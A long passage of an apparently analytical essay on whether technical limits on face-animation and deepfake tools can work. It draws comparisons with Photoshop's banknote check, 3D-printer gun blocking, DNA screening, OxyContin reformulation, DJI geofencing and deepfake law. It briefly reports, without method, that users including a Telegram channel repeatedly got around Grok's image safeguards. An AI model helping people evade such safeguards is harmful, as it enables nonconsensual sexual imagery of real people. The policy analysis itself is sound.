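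The check could detect a banknote from a square of 319 × 319 pixels, about 1.5% of the area of the full 3,524 × 1,906 pixel scan. Murdoch had to reduce the JPEG quality to 13 before the program stopped recognising a piece of a £20 note. By comparison, the classifier that Chen, Yin and colleagues trained to tell renderings from photographs lost much of its accuracy at quality 70. Detecting banknotes is easier because the code looks for a few known designs, while the classifier has to work on pictures of anything.

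Photoshop's banknote check mostly errs by missing notes. Murdoch could not get it to refuse an innocent picture, but others had reported that it was easy to get a note past it. He also thought a programmer could bypass the detection code without much difficulty. Adobe apparently chose this balance deliberately. It said it had rejected earlier versions from the central banks because they refused too many innocent pictures. Photoshop's customers open vast numbers of pictures that have nothing to do with money, so Adobe had a strong commercial reason to prefer missed notes to false refusals.

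A correct refusal can still obstruct a lawful user. US law allows colour illustrations of banknotes if they are one-sided and either less than three-quarters or more than one and a half times the real size. A designer who wants such an illustration for a textbook has to start with a detailed picture, and Photoshop cannot determine how large the printed version will be. Adobe refers these customers to a CBCDG website that explains each country's rules and may direct them to legal images.

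Some customers noticed Photoshop's counterfeit check, although CBCDG says consumers will notice no difference in how their products perform. In January 2004, the Associated Press reported that customers had filled Adobe's message boards with complaints about censorship, and that some feared restrictions on copyrighted or adult pictures would follow. More than 20 years later, the check still covers only banknotes.

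There is little evidence that the system reduces counterfeiting. CBCDG reports that levels of counterfeit currency are low, but it also describes the system as one of several protections, along with the security features in the notes and the public's habit of checking them. Any of these could explain the low levels. A forger who gets past Photoshop must still print the image on material that feels like a banknote.

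A face-animation tool lacks most of these advantages. If each of CBCDG's 32 members had 20 protected designs, the list would have 640 entries. The banks choose those designs, can add machine-detectable features, and want the system to work. There are billions of faces, and nobody can redesign them to make detection easier. A forged note must also closely match the genuine one, whereas a fake video of a politician can show him younger, thinner or badly lit and still deceive people. A counterfeiter also has to find convincing paper, a step that has no equivalent once a fake video is made.

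The method suits digital doubles better because the studios that make them can mark them. If several studios agreed on one watermark for the skin texture, a retargeting tool could refuse any head that carried it unless the user had a licence. This would protect the studios' own files against theft.

### Gun parts in 3D printers

When New York passed its law on 3D printers, the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, compared the idea to the limits on printing money. ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026) quotes him as calling it a potential "game changer". Ghost guns are firearms without serial numbers, so police find them hard to trace. People can make them at home, sometimes from printed parts.

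New York's governor signed the law on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) requires "blocking technology" that lets a print job begin only after an algorithm has checked that the file would not produce a firearm or an illegal part. The law covers unfinished frames, major components and the small devices that turn a pistol into a machine gun. Its definition of a printer also includes machines that cut objects from a block of material.

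Several steps have to come first:

1. Within 90 days, state agencies convene a group of experts in printing, AI, security and firearms.
2. The group has up to a year to recommend minimum standards.
3. The state has nine months to turn the recommendations into rules.
4. The ban on selling printers without blocking technology begins a year after the rules.

If each step takes the longest time allowed, the ban begins around the middle of 2029. If the experts conclude that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state need not issue rules until they conclude otherwise. New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) also lets gunsmiths who hold both state and federal licences buy an unrestricted printer after the attorney general has verified the licences.

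The statute also authorises the state to keep a library of gun designs, including scans of seized weapons, and to share it with printer manufacturers and other experts under safeguards. This gives New York the equivalent of the central banks' list. A central bank knows about a new note years before the public does, but the people who design printed guns do not cooperate, so the state will probably learn of a new gun part after somebody has published or printed it.

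#### The case for blocking

The campaign group Everytown, which supported the law, argues that printed guns are spreading quickly. Everytown reports in *New York Shuts Down the ‘Plastic Pipeline’* (2026) that New York City police recovered nearly 600 ghost guns in 2022, four of them 3D-printed, and that by 2024 the printed share had risen to nearly a quarter. It also cites a poll in which 74% of New Yorkers supported the requirement.

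These figures show a rapid rise from a very low level. They also imply that a perfect printer check would have had no effect on more than three-quarters of the ghost guns recovered in 2024. Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing* puts seizures of 3D-printed firearms in the city at over 600 in 2022, which contradicts Everytown's count. That figure probably includes ghost guns of every kind.

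Farrar's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* describes supporters' argument as a bet that the check need not stop everyone, because most would-be gunmakers will give up if the printer refuses. One member of the face-swapping project favoured restrictions for the same reason. The law does not yet require any printer to carry the technology, so there is no evidence of its effect on crime.

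#### Whether software can recognise a gun part

Critics say it can't, because harmless parts share the same shapes. In an Associated Press report, Lieb (2026) cites a digital rights campaigner's warning that some pipes look like gun parts, and that an S-shaped wall hook might resemble a part used to convert a semi-automatic weapon. 3D Printing Industry also lists door hinges and tool housings as examples. Lieb quotes the head of the Association of 3D Printing, which supports the legislation, as saying "it's not going to work".

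Another objection is that people could disguise a forbidden part. Weinberg (2026) expects a printer with a modest processor to use hashes, which change whenever the file does, so a small edit that leaves the part working would hide it from the list. He considers matching by shape fragile too.

The Columbia benchmark tested both methods. To build it, researchers took 28 designs for a device that converts Glock pistols into machine guns and altered them in ways that might fool a detector but would leave them printable. With the altered versions, the benchmark has about 9,200 forbidden shapes, plus 4,400 ordinary ones, such as scanned household objects and mechanical parts. It reserves about 4,000 forbidden and 1,000 ordinary shapes for the final test.

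Hashing did no better than guessing, as Weinberg predicted. But a method based on geometry missed only two of the roughly 4,000 forbidden shapes and raised no false alarms. It treats the surface of an object like a bell and calculates the tones at which it would ring. In mathematical terms, it looks for the values of λ for which some pattern f on the surface satisfies

Δf = −λf

where Δ (the Laplace–Beltrami operator) measures how much f at each point differs from its surroundings. The list of λ values depends on the shape and not on how the file describes it, so turning the object round or rebuilding its surface from different triangles makes little difference. The calculation took about a tenth of a second per file on a laptop.

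This result answers Weinberg's objection for disguised copies of known designs, but it is weaker evidence about mistaken refusals. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.3%, a test on 1,000 ordinary shapes would produce no false alarms about one time in 20, yet that rate would mean 3,000 mistaken refusals in every million innocent print jobs. The benchmark's target is one in 10,000, which its creators say they would need far more data to guarantee. The ordinary shapes were also not chosen for their resemblance to gun parts, so the test provides little evidence about the hooks and pipes that worry the critics.

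New designs are a more serious gap. The detectors recognise only the devices in their catalogue and disguised versions of them, and their creators acknowledge that any other design would go undetected. The creators suggest that a future detector would have to work out whether a shape could function as a forbidden device. An earlier proposal, *C3PO* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2018), had the same limitation in a stronger form. It trained networks to recognise weapons from either the printer's instructions or camera images of the object being printed, so that the printer could stop partway. The 62,200 pictures for the first method all came from 22 models, which is too few to represent everything people print.

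#### Where the check would run

A program called a slicer cuts a 3D model into layers and turns them into a long list of movements. The printer normally receives only this list, with no representation of the whole object. EFF, a digital rights group, cites a simple rectangular part whose list is 173,490 lines long. It argues that many printers lack the computing power to rebuild the shape and compare it with a library. The manufacturer would have to send every job to a server, which exposes customers' designs, or make the printer accept only jobs signed by an approved slicer.

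The Columbia test assumes access to the complete model in the slicer. The slicer is probably the best place for a check, but checking there ties the customer to the manufacturer's software. EFF fears that manufacturers will use this control to sell their own materials, and that owners will be stuck if the company closes. In *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier compares the whole plan to copy protection, which also tries to stop general-purpose computers from doing specific things.

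Farrar also reports a worry that a list made for guns will grow to include political symbols, repair parts or fan art. A face-animation tool with a blocklist invites similar requests, for example from a studio that wants to block every character resembling one of its own.

#### What became of California's bill

California's AB 2047 was originally stricter than New York's measure. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) shows that earlier versions would have banned the sale of unapproved printers from 1 December 2029 and made it a crime to disable the blocking technology in order to make guns. The legislature removed both provisions before passing the bill.

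The governor approved the weaker version on 26 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), requires the state's Department of Justice to check every quarter, starting by July 2027, whether ASTM International has published a standard for blocking technology. ASTM is a private organisation that writes technical standards for industry. If ASTM publishes a standard showing that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to issue rules or guidance, and the sales ban follows a year later. If there is no standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking. Printers used only for film props are exempt.

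Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, predicts that ASTM will never publish a standard because reliable detection is impossible, which would leave the law without effect. The Columbia results show that "impossible" is too strong for known designs. But a standards committee would also have to agree on acceptable error rates for all other designs, and nobody has yet measured the actual rates.

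#### How far the lesson carries over

Gun parts are easier to recognise than faces in one respect, because a conversion device has to fit a particular pistol, which limits how much anyone can change its shape. A likeness only has to be recognisable to people, so it can vary more, as caricatures and blended faces show.

A library of forbidden items misses new ones, and this problem is much worse for faces than for gun parts. A state library can grow to include most of the gun files in circulation because many people download the same ones. Abusers of face-animation tools often target a classmate, colleague or former partner, whose face no library would contain.

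The geometric method could also be used to detect stolen cartoon characters. Each is a known 3D shape, and an abuser who wants the audience to recognise it can't alter it much. A retargeting tool could compare each imported character with a library supplied by studios and refuse those the user had no licence to animate. This would address the misuse of children's characters that Girbig and colleagues worried about, which returning only slider settings cannot prevent. No one appears to have tested the method on character rigs, and it might confuse characters built from the same standard head.

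### DNA made to order

A laboratory that needs a gene can send its DNA sequence to a company that makes the molecule and mails it. The company can screen the order before making anything. Its software compares the sequence, and the protein it would produce, with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. These databases are based largely on government control lists, but the companies and the developers of screening software have to decide which sequences to include. If the software reports a match, trained staff review it.

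The company also checks who the customer is, where they work and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. It can therefore supply a sequence to a vaccine laboratory and refuse the same sequence to a stranger. Photoshop has no comparable way to tell a textbook designer from a forger.

Many leading DNA synthesis companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has a common screening protocol and estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Screening was still largely voluntary in the United States in 2025. There is little public evidence of how many harmful orders screening has prevented, and serious attempts are presumably rare.

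There is better evidence of how the software handles a new threat, AI-designed proteins whose sequences differ considerably from natural ones but which may do the same job. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether screening would recognise redesigned versions of harmful proteins. The Microsoft-led team produced more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins on a computer and submitted them to four screening programs.

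The programs were good at recognising the natural proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. The researchers then worked with the developers on an update, which detected about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The team did not make any of the proteins, so the judgement about which ones would work rests on computer predictions, and some of the variants would probably have been harmless. The researchers also withheld sensitive data from general publication and let a biosecurity organisation decide who may see it.

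Missing 3% would be a serious weakness in a filter that an abuser could test privately as often as they liked. But ordering DNA gets riskier with each attempt, because the company knows the customer, charges for the order, and can investigate a series of suspicious requests. The provider of a hosted face-animation tool can do much the same and suspend an account after several refused jobs, but the maker of a downloadable tool never learns about the attempts.

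The update was effective because the screening software runs at the company, so customers cannot keep an older version or delete the check. A hosted tool has the same advantage, but owners of 3D printers might decline an update.

The most important difference between DNA and video is that a DNA design still has to be manufactured. A person with a dangerous sequence in a computer file needs someone to make the molecule, and the supplier can examine the order first. A face-animation program produces the finished video itself, so if the user runs it on their own computer, the clip reaches its victims or its audience without passing through anyone who could refuse it. Machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory weaken the protection in a similar way, because the supplier then sells equipment instead of individual sequences.

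### Four conditions for success

A forbidden-object check needs a set of objects that someone can list, an authority that keeps the list up to date, a supplier that users cannot avoid, and errors that honest customers will tolerate. The first three conditions and the detector's accuracy determine how much misuse the check can block. Let L be the share of harmful jobs whose object is on the list, S the share that go through a tool with the check, and D the share of those that the software recognises. If the three are independent, then

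share blocked = L × S × D

Suppose a printer's detector is as accurate as Columbia's and finds 99.95% of the listed designs. If half of the gun parts people try to print are in the library and 60% of the printers they use have the detector, it blocks 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9995, or about 30%, of attempts. A perfect detector would raise this by less than 0.02 percentage points. Adding designs to the library or getting rid of unrestricted printers would achieve far more. The real figure would be lower than 30%, because determined users look for an unlisted design or an old printer. Lieb cites an industry estimate that more than three million 3D printers already exist worldwide.

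Without an authority to update the library, L falls each year as people design new parts. False refusals do not appear in the formula, but they affect S because they give honest users a reason to avoid the tools that make them.

| Condition | Banknotes | Gun parts | DNA orders | Real people's faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A set someone can list | Yes, a limited number of fixed designs | Only known designs | Mostly, including many variants | No |
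| An authority that maintains the list | Central banks | New York State, if it builds the library | Governments and screening developers | None for the general public |
| A supplier users cannot avoid | No, adoption is voluntary | No, older printers remain in use | Mostly, for customers without their own machine | No, downloadable models exist |
| Tolerable errors | Yes, at the price of missed notes | Unproven for look-alike parts | Probably, because staff review matches | Not yet for photograph filters |

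DNA screening comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Banknote detection fails the supplier condition, and is useful mainly because forgers face other obstacles. A general-purpose tool that tries to refuse real people's faces meets none of the conditions well. It could meet the second for a limited group, such as actors whose union or agent kept a register, but L would be small because most potential victims are not actors.

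Even a complete register of human faces would not be enough to decide which faces to refuse, because the same face may be allowed or forbidden depending on the licence. The DNA companies handle this by checking the customer as well as the sequence, and a professional retargeting service could do the same. If studios submitted 200 new realistic characters a week and an employee spent ten minutes on each project file and licence, the work would take about 33 hours a week, or one full-time job. The employee could also ask a studio for an explanation instead of rejecting its character. A free phone app with millions of users could not afford such a review.

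### Limits that could meet the conditions

A closed cast of licensed characters is more promising because it replaces the list of forbidden faces with a list of permitted ones. The user chooses a robot, a squirrel or a dragon from a menu and supplies the expressions. Every face outside the cast is unavailable by default, so the toolmaker doesn't need to know whose faces to block. The cast might contain 200 characters, each with a contract, and the toolmaker and the character owners can keep that list current without the state's help.

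A menu also removes most of the errors, because the tool no longer has to check whether a face is real. It cannot misclassify an invented hero as a photograph or let a recompressed photograph through. Customers who want a character outside the cast will complain, but they will know about the restriction before they start work, and the maker can review and add characters one at a time.

How well the limit holds depends on what the model can draw. If a general portrait animator is restricted only by a menu, anyone who gets around the menu can animate any face. A better design would follow the original deepfake model and give each character its own decoder, as Choi and colleagues' system does. The product would contain decoders only for the cast. A user who copied the weights still could not produce a real person's face, although someone with the training code could add a decoder for one.

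A closed cast must also contain only characters that nobody could mistake for a real person. If it includes realistic digital doubles of actors, a user who writes their own script can still make one of them endorse a fraud. With drawn characters, the remaining abuse is mostly of the characters themselves, such as making a children's favourite perform something obscene. Unlike people whose photographs are online, the characters' owners can decide whether to accept that risk when they license them.

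## Whether blocked users go elsewhere, and what is left to law

A closed cast keeps real people's faces out of one product, but someone who wants to use such a face can look for another product. Criminologists call this displacement. One view is that displacement makes limits futile because there are so many alternatives, and several members of the face-swapping project took roughly this view of filters. Another is that a little extra effort stops most would-be abusers, because most of them are unskilled or acting on impulse.

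Both views are claims about two quantities. Let d be the share of blocked users who get their result elsewhere, and h the harm they then do, relative to the harm the limit prevented. Then

net harm prevented = harm blocked × (1 − d × h)

If 60% of blocked users switch to something twice as harmful as what the limit prevented, the limit increases total harm, because those users cause 1.2 times (0.6 × 2) the harm it prevented.

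In one case, d was small. Household gas in Britain once contained enough carbon monoxide to kill, and in 1963 it accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide for reasons unrelated to suicide. By 1975 suicide by gas had almost disappeared, and annual suicides by all methods had fallen from 5,714 to 3,693, according to Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew's *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*. Suicides rose in most other European countries over the same period. Other methods remained available, but most people who would have used gas apparently did not turn to them.

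### A pill that was harder to crush

The best-measured case of displacement had the opposite result. OxyContin is a tablet that releases the opioid painkiller oxycodone over about 12 hours. People misused the original version by crushing it to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a tablet that was hard to crush and turned to gel in water. Patients who swallowed it as prescribed still got the same drug, so the change resembles an interface limit.

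The new tablet did deter this kind of misuse. Theodore Cicero, Matthew Ellis and Hilary Surratt surveyed people entering treatment for opioid dependence and reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6% to 12.8% in less than two years. Among those interviewed who had misused both versions, 24% had found a way around the new design, and 66% had switched to another opioid, most often heroin.

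Two teams of economists then estimated the effect on deaths. In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, published in 2019, William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power looked for the month in which the trends in opioid consumption and heroin deaths changed. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to rise a month later. The rise was steeper in places where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get before the change. Combined deaths from heroin and other opioids did not fall. They estimated that one heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new tablet prevented, which makes d × h about 1.

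Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Liccardo Pacula compared states in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018). Heroin deaths rose fastest where OxyContin misuse had been most common, as would be expected if the reformulated tablet pushed people towards heroin. They attributed up to 80% of the threefold national rise in heroin deaths to the reformulation.

The comparison between states matters because other things changed at about the same time, so timing alone could not separate the causes. Florida, for example, was starting to close clinics that sold opioids freely, but a crackdown in one state does not easily explain a pattern across the whole country. In a later study, Powell and Pacula found that deaths involving fentanyl and cocaine also rose more in the states that had more misuse beforehand. A limit's effect can therefore look better after one year than after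 ten.

### Why the next tool matters

People dependent on opioids had a daily need, and dealers already sold a stronger substitute. Someone tempted to animate a classmate's photograph has no such need and may lose interest after a refusal, but can find a substitute much more easily. *How Deepfakes Have Become a Safety Threat* (Anika K, 2026) describes a report from a law centre in Delhi that lists free and cheap tools, and the app stores that carry them, among the reasons sexual deepfakes are easy to make.

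A simple model shows when each of the two views is right. Suppose a share q of the available tools have an effective limit, and a user tries k tools, chosen at random, before giving up. The limits stop that user only if every attempt fails, so

share of users stopped = qᵏ

| Share of tools with a limit | Gives up after 1 tool | Gives up after 3 tools | Gives up after 10 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |
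| 90% | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

If half of the tools have limits, they stop half of the impulsive users and almost none of the persistent ones. If 90% have limits, they stop most people who try three tools. The first company to add a limit achieves little against persistent users, and each later one achieves more. The table is probably too optimistic because it assumes that users choose tools at random, when search engines and forums direct them to tools that work.

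People's persistence also varies with the kind of abuse. A fraudster who expects to earn thousands from a fake video call will try many tools, but a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may give up sooner, unless a friend sends a link to another tool.

### Restrictions on image tools in 2026

On 14 January 2026, after weeks of criticism, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. DW reports that the restriction also covered paying subscribers. SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, notes that X also said it would block the generation of such pictures where they are illegal. This block depends on local law, so a request refused in one country may be allowed in another.

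Gizmodo also describes one set of rules for users who tagged the Grok account in a post and another for those who opened the Grok tab. The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that the block was not yet working, and TechSpot (2026) cited reports that it was easy to bypass. In the same month, in an article that Ding and colleagues cite, 404 Media reported on a Telegram channel whose members repeatedly got around Grok's safeguards, so those users had no need to go elsewhere.

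These reports cover how well the restriction worked on X but don't include a count of victims. Even if Grok's output had dropped from thousands of sexualised images an hour to zero, some users might have moved to a nudification app. That move could still have reduced the harm, because Grok posted its edits publicly, often in reply to the victim's own photograph, while an app gives the picture only to the person who asked for it. Only some of those people would share it, so h could be less than 1 even if d were high.

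Apple's review guidelines ban overtly sexual material, so apps that undress people in photographs broke its rules, but Apple still had to remove such apps after press coverage. The number of removals reflects only what is available in the store. Apple has unusual control over what people can install on an iPhone, but anyone with a browser can still visit a nudification website.

Model-sharing sites provide more direct evidence of displacement. 404 Media called Civitai's ban on models of real people a major blow to the makers of nonconsensual AI pornography. Users then uploaded copies of the models to Hugging Face, so a determined group preserved its tools. We cannot tell from the copies how many people kept using the models, because casual users who had found them on Civitai may not have moved to Hugging Face.

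It is also unclear how many Sora users switched to other video generators after OpenAI closed the service. In *The enforced technical mandate*, a 2026 law article, Romero-Moreno argues that withdrawing a moderated service does not reduce the overall risk while open models offer the same ability. He cites a paper on Open-Sora 2.0, a video generator of commercial quality that its developers trained for $200,000, so substitutes do exist. They may lack Sora's consent checks, which would make them more dangerous than Sora was.

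*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, a 2026 paper cited in *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), has a pessimistic title. Researchers could test whether a restriction reduces harm by copying the design of the OxyContin studies. They could compare schools where many pupils had used a particular app with schools where few had, before and after the app added a limit. If reports of fake nudes from any source fell faster in the first group, the restriction would have reduced harm. The schools would have to record cases in the same way throughout.

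### A limit that courts reinforced

Some toolmakers have had help from courts and the police. Cobalt Strike, first developed in 2012, tests a company's defences by imitating an attack. It runs a small program called a beacon on the target computer, which lets the tester control that computer from outside. Fortra, the security company that has owned Cobalt Strike since 2020, vets customers before selling to them, but criminals use cracked copies of older versions from illegal marketplaces. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* links Cobalt Strike to dozens of ransomware attacks on healthcare institutions and to the 2022 attack on Costa Rica's government.

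Vetting controlled sales but had no effect on copies already in circulation. In March 2023, a US federal court allowed Fortra, Microsoft and a health-sector security group to act against the servers that criminals used to control their beacons. They could notify internet providers, who then took the servers offline. British police led an international operation that flagged 690 internet addresses in 27 countries, and providers took down 593 of them, or 86%. Fortra reports that the partners seized more than 200 domains and that the average time from detection to takedown fell to less than two weeks worldwide. Fortra also kept updating the program's protection against cracking.

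Fortra says the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in use fell by 80% over two years. Fortra makes the program and has an interest in showing that it is under control, and the figure counts copies of that program alone. Microsoft reported in 2022 that some attackers were already adopting Sliver, an open-source program with a similar purpose. The 80% fall is good evidence that criminals used Cobalt Strike less, but weaker evidence that they attacked fewer hospitals.

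The takedowns worked because a beacon has to contact a server, which investigators can find and have disconnected. A cracked face-animation program can run on a laptop with no internet connection. Its video may appear on a platform, but the video need not contain anything that identifies the copy that made it. Courts would have more success against hosted tools and the websites that distribute cracked ones.

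### A limit that its maker withdrew

The drone manufacturer DJI, by contrast, has loosened its limits. For about a decade, its software stopped drones from taking off in or entering certain areas, such as those around major airports. Professional pilots with permission to fly there had to ask DJI to unlock the area. In January 2025, the company replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. It had made similar changes in Europe the year before.

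DJI said the change matched the regulators' principle that operators are responsible for following the rules. It pointed out that the Federal Aviation Administration did not require manufacturers to block flights, and that Remote ID, a system that makes drones broadcast their identity and location, had given the authorities a way to find offenders. It also said that waiting for an unlock had delayed legitimate work, including emergency services' work. All of these are reasons to rely on law instead of design. Brendan Schulman, a former head of policy at DJI, warned that the change could have a large effect on safety, especially among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions.

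Schulman's objection concerns impulsive and careless users, whom a block is most likely to stop. A pilot who intends to fly over a prison can buy another drone or modify the one they have, but a beginner who does not know about a nearby airport will probably not go to that trouble. Identification works less well against the beginner's mistake because it helps mainly after the flight.

DJI's decision shows how easily the maker of a face-animation tool could remove a voluntary limit. The blocks annoyed paying customers, no regulator required them, and DJI could remove them with a software update. The deepfake equivalent of Remote ID would be a log or watermark that leads investigators to the user. But a drone has to be in the restricted area while it breaks the rule, so nearby police can receive its signal, whereas a deepfake may surface months after it was made, without its watermark, in a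 country whose police have no interest in the case.

### What software has to leave to courts

Whether a video deceives depends on what its audience believes, so the law has to consider facts outside the file. According to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), French criminal law, for example, applies to people who distribute videos that use someone's likeness without consent, if the videos' artificial nature is neither obvious nor stated. A comedian who tells viewers that a video is fake can therefore share a clip that a fraudster cannot, and a court can consider how each of them presented it.

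Ordinary laws against fraud and defamation can also apply, but victims or prosecutors first have to find someone to hold responsible. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) describes this as the main weakness of suing users in the United States. Many users are anonymous or abroad, and teenagers usually can't pay damages. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act largely protects platforms from liability for what users post. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but other people may have saved them by then.

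Someone can abuse a fictional character using only slider settings, so protecting characters also falls largely to the law. The owner can sue for copyright infringement, but some unauthorised uses are lawful parody, and whether a use is lawful can depend on its message.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered such a case in 2014, in *Deckmyn v Vandersteen*. A politician from a Flemish nationalist party had handed out calendars whose cover imitated that of a *Suske en Wiske* comic book. In the original, a character scatters coins to a crowd. On the calendar, the mayor of Ghent throws them to a crowd that includes veiled women and people of colour. The court held that a parody has to evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it, and express humour or mockery. National courts must also weigh free expression against the owner's interests, which include not having the work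 associated with a discriminatory message. Software could compare the two drawings but could not weigh these interests.

### Making missing safeguards a product defect

The law can also require the limits themselves. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues propose doing this through product liability, the body of law that lets people sue the maker of a dangerous product. A product has a design defect if it lacks a safety measure whose benefits outweigh its costs. They argue that an AI tool is defective if it lets people make sexual deepfakes of identifiable individuals easily, anonymously and without leaving a trace. Their article proposes several remedies:

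- The tool should record who made each sexual deepfake, for example by requiring an account or embedding a watermark that leads to one.
- It should limit the use of identifiable people in sexual images. A company could let users make such images only from written descriptions, with no option to upload a photograph.
- The safeguards should depend on the danger. A user who wants a picture of an armchair shaped like an avocado can remain anonymous.

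Removing the upload button is an interface limit in the strict sense, and it would protect private individuals whose faces the model has not learned to generate. It protects celebrities less well, as Bryan Cranston's appearance in Sora videos showed, so a developer would also have to block requests for well-known people. Traceability deters abuse and helps victims sue users who would otherwise remain anonymous.

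A company that adopted these safeguards would not be liable if someone still caused harm. This makes the proposal more attractive to developers than liability for every deepfake, but courts would have to decide how effective a safeguard must be, since the term covers both a filter that stops 60% of attempts and one that stops 99%.

The test for a design defect compares a safeguard's cost with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs a toolmaker $40,000 a year and would stop 20 abusive clips, each causing $5,000 of harm. It would prevent $100,000 of harm, so leaving it out looks like a defect. The toolmaker might reply that 15 of the 20 abusers would use a rival product, which reduces the benefit to $25,000, less than the safeguard costs. If courts accepted this defence, every toolmaker could make the same argument and none would add the safeguard. Holding all of them liable avoids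 this, because blocked abusers would be less likely to find a rival product without the safeguard, at least among companies that a court can reach.

American plaintiffs would face several obstacles. US courts have not settled whether software is a product, although a federal court in Florida treated a companion chatbot as one in 2025. The toolmaker may argue that the user, rather than the tool, caused the harm. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues compare the toolmaker to a person who leaves a loaded gun in a playground and can be liable even if someone else fires it. Courts may also hesitate to award compensation when nobody was physically injured. One alternative would be to make the company give up its profits from the harmful product.

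The argument is weakest for political deepfakes. The article concedes that courts are unlikely to recognise a duty towards democracy in general, because no particular person is harmed, and that US law gives political speech its strongest protection. It also predicts some indirect benefit, since a tool that traces sexual deepfakes can trace political ones too.

European law already treats software as a product. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it covers psychological harm only if medically recognised. A victim who is humiliated but has no diagnosis would have to rely on another law.

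### Banning tools made for abuse

Legislators can also ban a tool outright. The British government proposed in February 2025 to make it a crime to possess or supply AI tools designed to make sexual images of children, and said in December 2025 that it would also ban nudification tools. The European Union amended its AI Act in 2026 to prohibit systems for making sexual images of children, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Romero-Moreno refers to "functional bans" that begin in December 2026.

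A ban on purpose-built tools barely affects honest users and gives hosting companies, app stores and payment processors a clear reason to refuse the business. But if the ban depends on how a tool is advertised, sellers can easily evade it, for example by marketing a nudification app as a photo editor. The European ban therefore also covers systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. That wording could cover a general face-animation tool whose maker never intended it for pornography. The maker of a tool that exports only slider settings would have little difficulty complying.

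### Denmark's likeness bill

Denmark's approach targets publication. Culture minister Zenia Stampe introduced a bill on 8 October 2026 to ban sharing realistic digital imitations of people without their consent, and hopes it will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The bill follows a June 2025 agreement between political parties. An earlier version, the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, sets out how the protection would work.

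The draft covers a person's appearance and voice, and it applies to everyone, including foreigners. Protection lasts until 50 years after death, which would give relatives of the dead people shown in Sora videos a clearer basis for objecting. Performers get separate protection against imitations of their performances. These rules don't protect invented characters, because they have no personal likeness, though an actor who plays one may have a claim.

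The Danish draft would put the general likeness rule in the Copyright Act but leave it out of the Act's list of punishable offences. The rule is mainly meant to make unauthorised imitations illegal content, so that platforms have to act on reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. Danish criminal law already punishes some sexual deepfakes, even if the person who made them never shared them.

The draft places no duty on toolmakers. A user could still animate a neighbour's face at home, and the new rule would apply only if the video reached the public. But the rule might encourage toolmakers to adopt consent enrolment, because customers who publish the results would want proof of permission. A signed record of consent could also help a platform reject a false complaint.

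Caricature, satire and social criticism are exempt, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or important interests. Someone turned a photograph from Stampe's profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She found it invasive and said that viewers could mistake such a video for the real person, even if it ended with a satire notice. She accepts that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it.

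### Objections

The Danish think tank Justitia objected to that exception in its response to the draft. A parliamentary question, Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*, repeats its concern that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", which could leave people unsure what satire they may publish. The uncertainty matters most on platforms, where a moderator with a queue of complaints will find it safer to remove a sketch than to study it for months as a court can. A politician could then suppress a lawful parody throughout an election campaign just by reporting it.

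A legal duty to build limits into tools could restrict speech even earlier, by preventing people from making the parody at all. Requiring traceability could also restrict speech. A satirist in an authoritarian country may have good reason not to create an account, and a log kept for victims can also help a government find its critics. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suggest requiring traceability only for depictions of real people, but that would still include political satire. Applying the duty only to sexual images would protect most political speech and still cover one of the most harmful uses.

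Open-source developers complain instead that the law may hold them responsible for software they no longer control. A volunteer who publishes a model with a filter cannot stop someone in another country from removing the filter. The EU's Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption protects hobbyists, but it also covers some of the models that nudification services may rely on. A company that builds a paid service on free code does not get the exemption, so the law can still apply to it.

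A blanket exemption for open code would create a loophole, while full liability could discourage people from publishing useful research. Judging developers by what they could reasonably have done before release would be fairer. For example, the developer of a retargeting model could train it to return point movements instead of pictures, or leave out the decoders that draw real people. If the developer had done so and a stranger later attached an image generator, there would be little reason to blame the developer.

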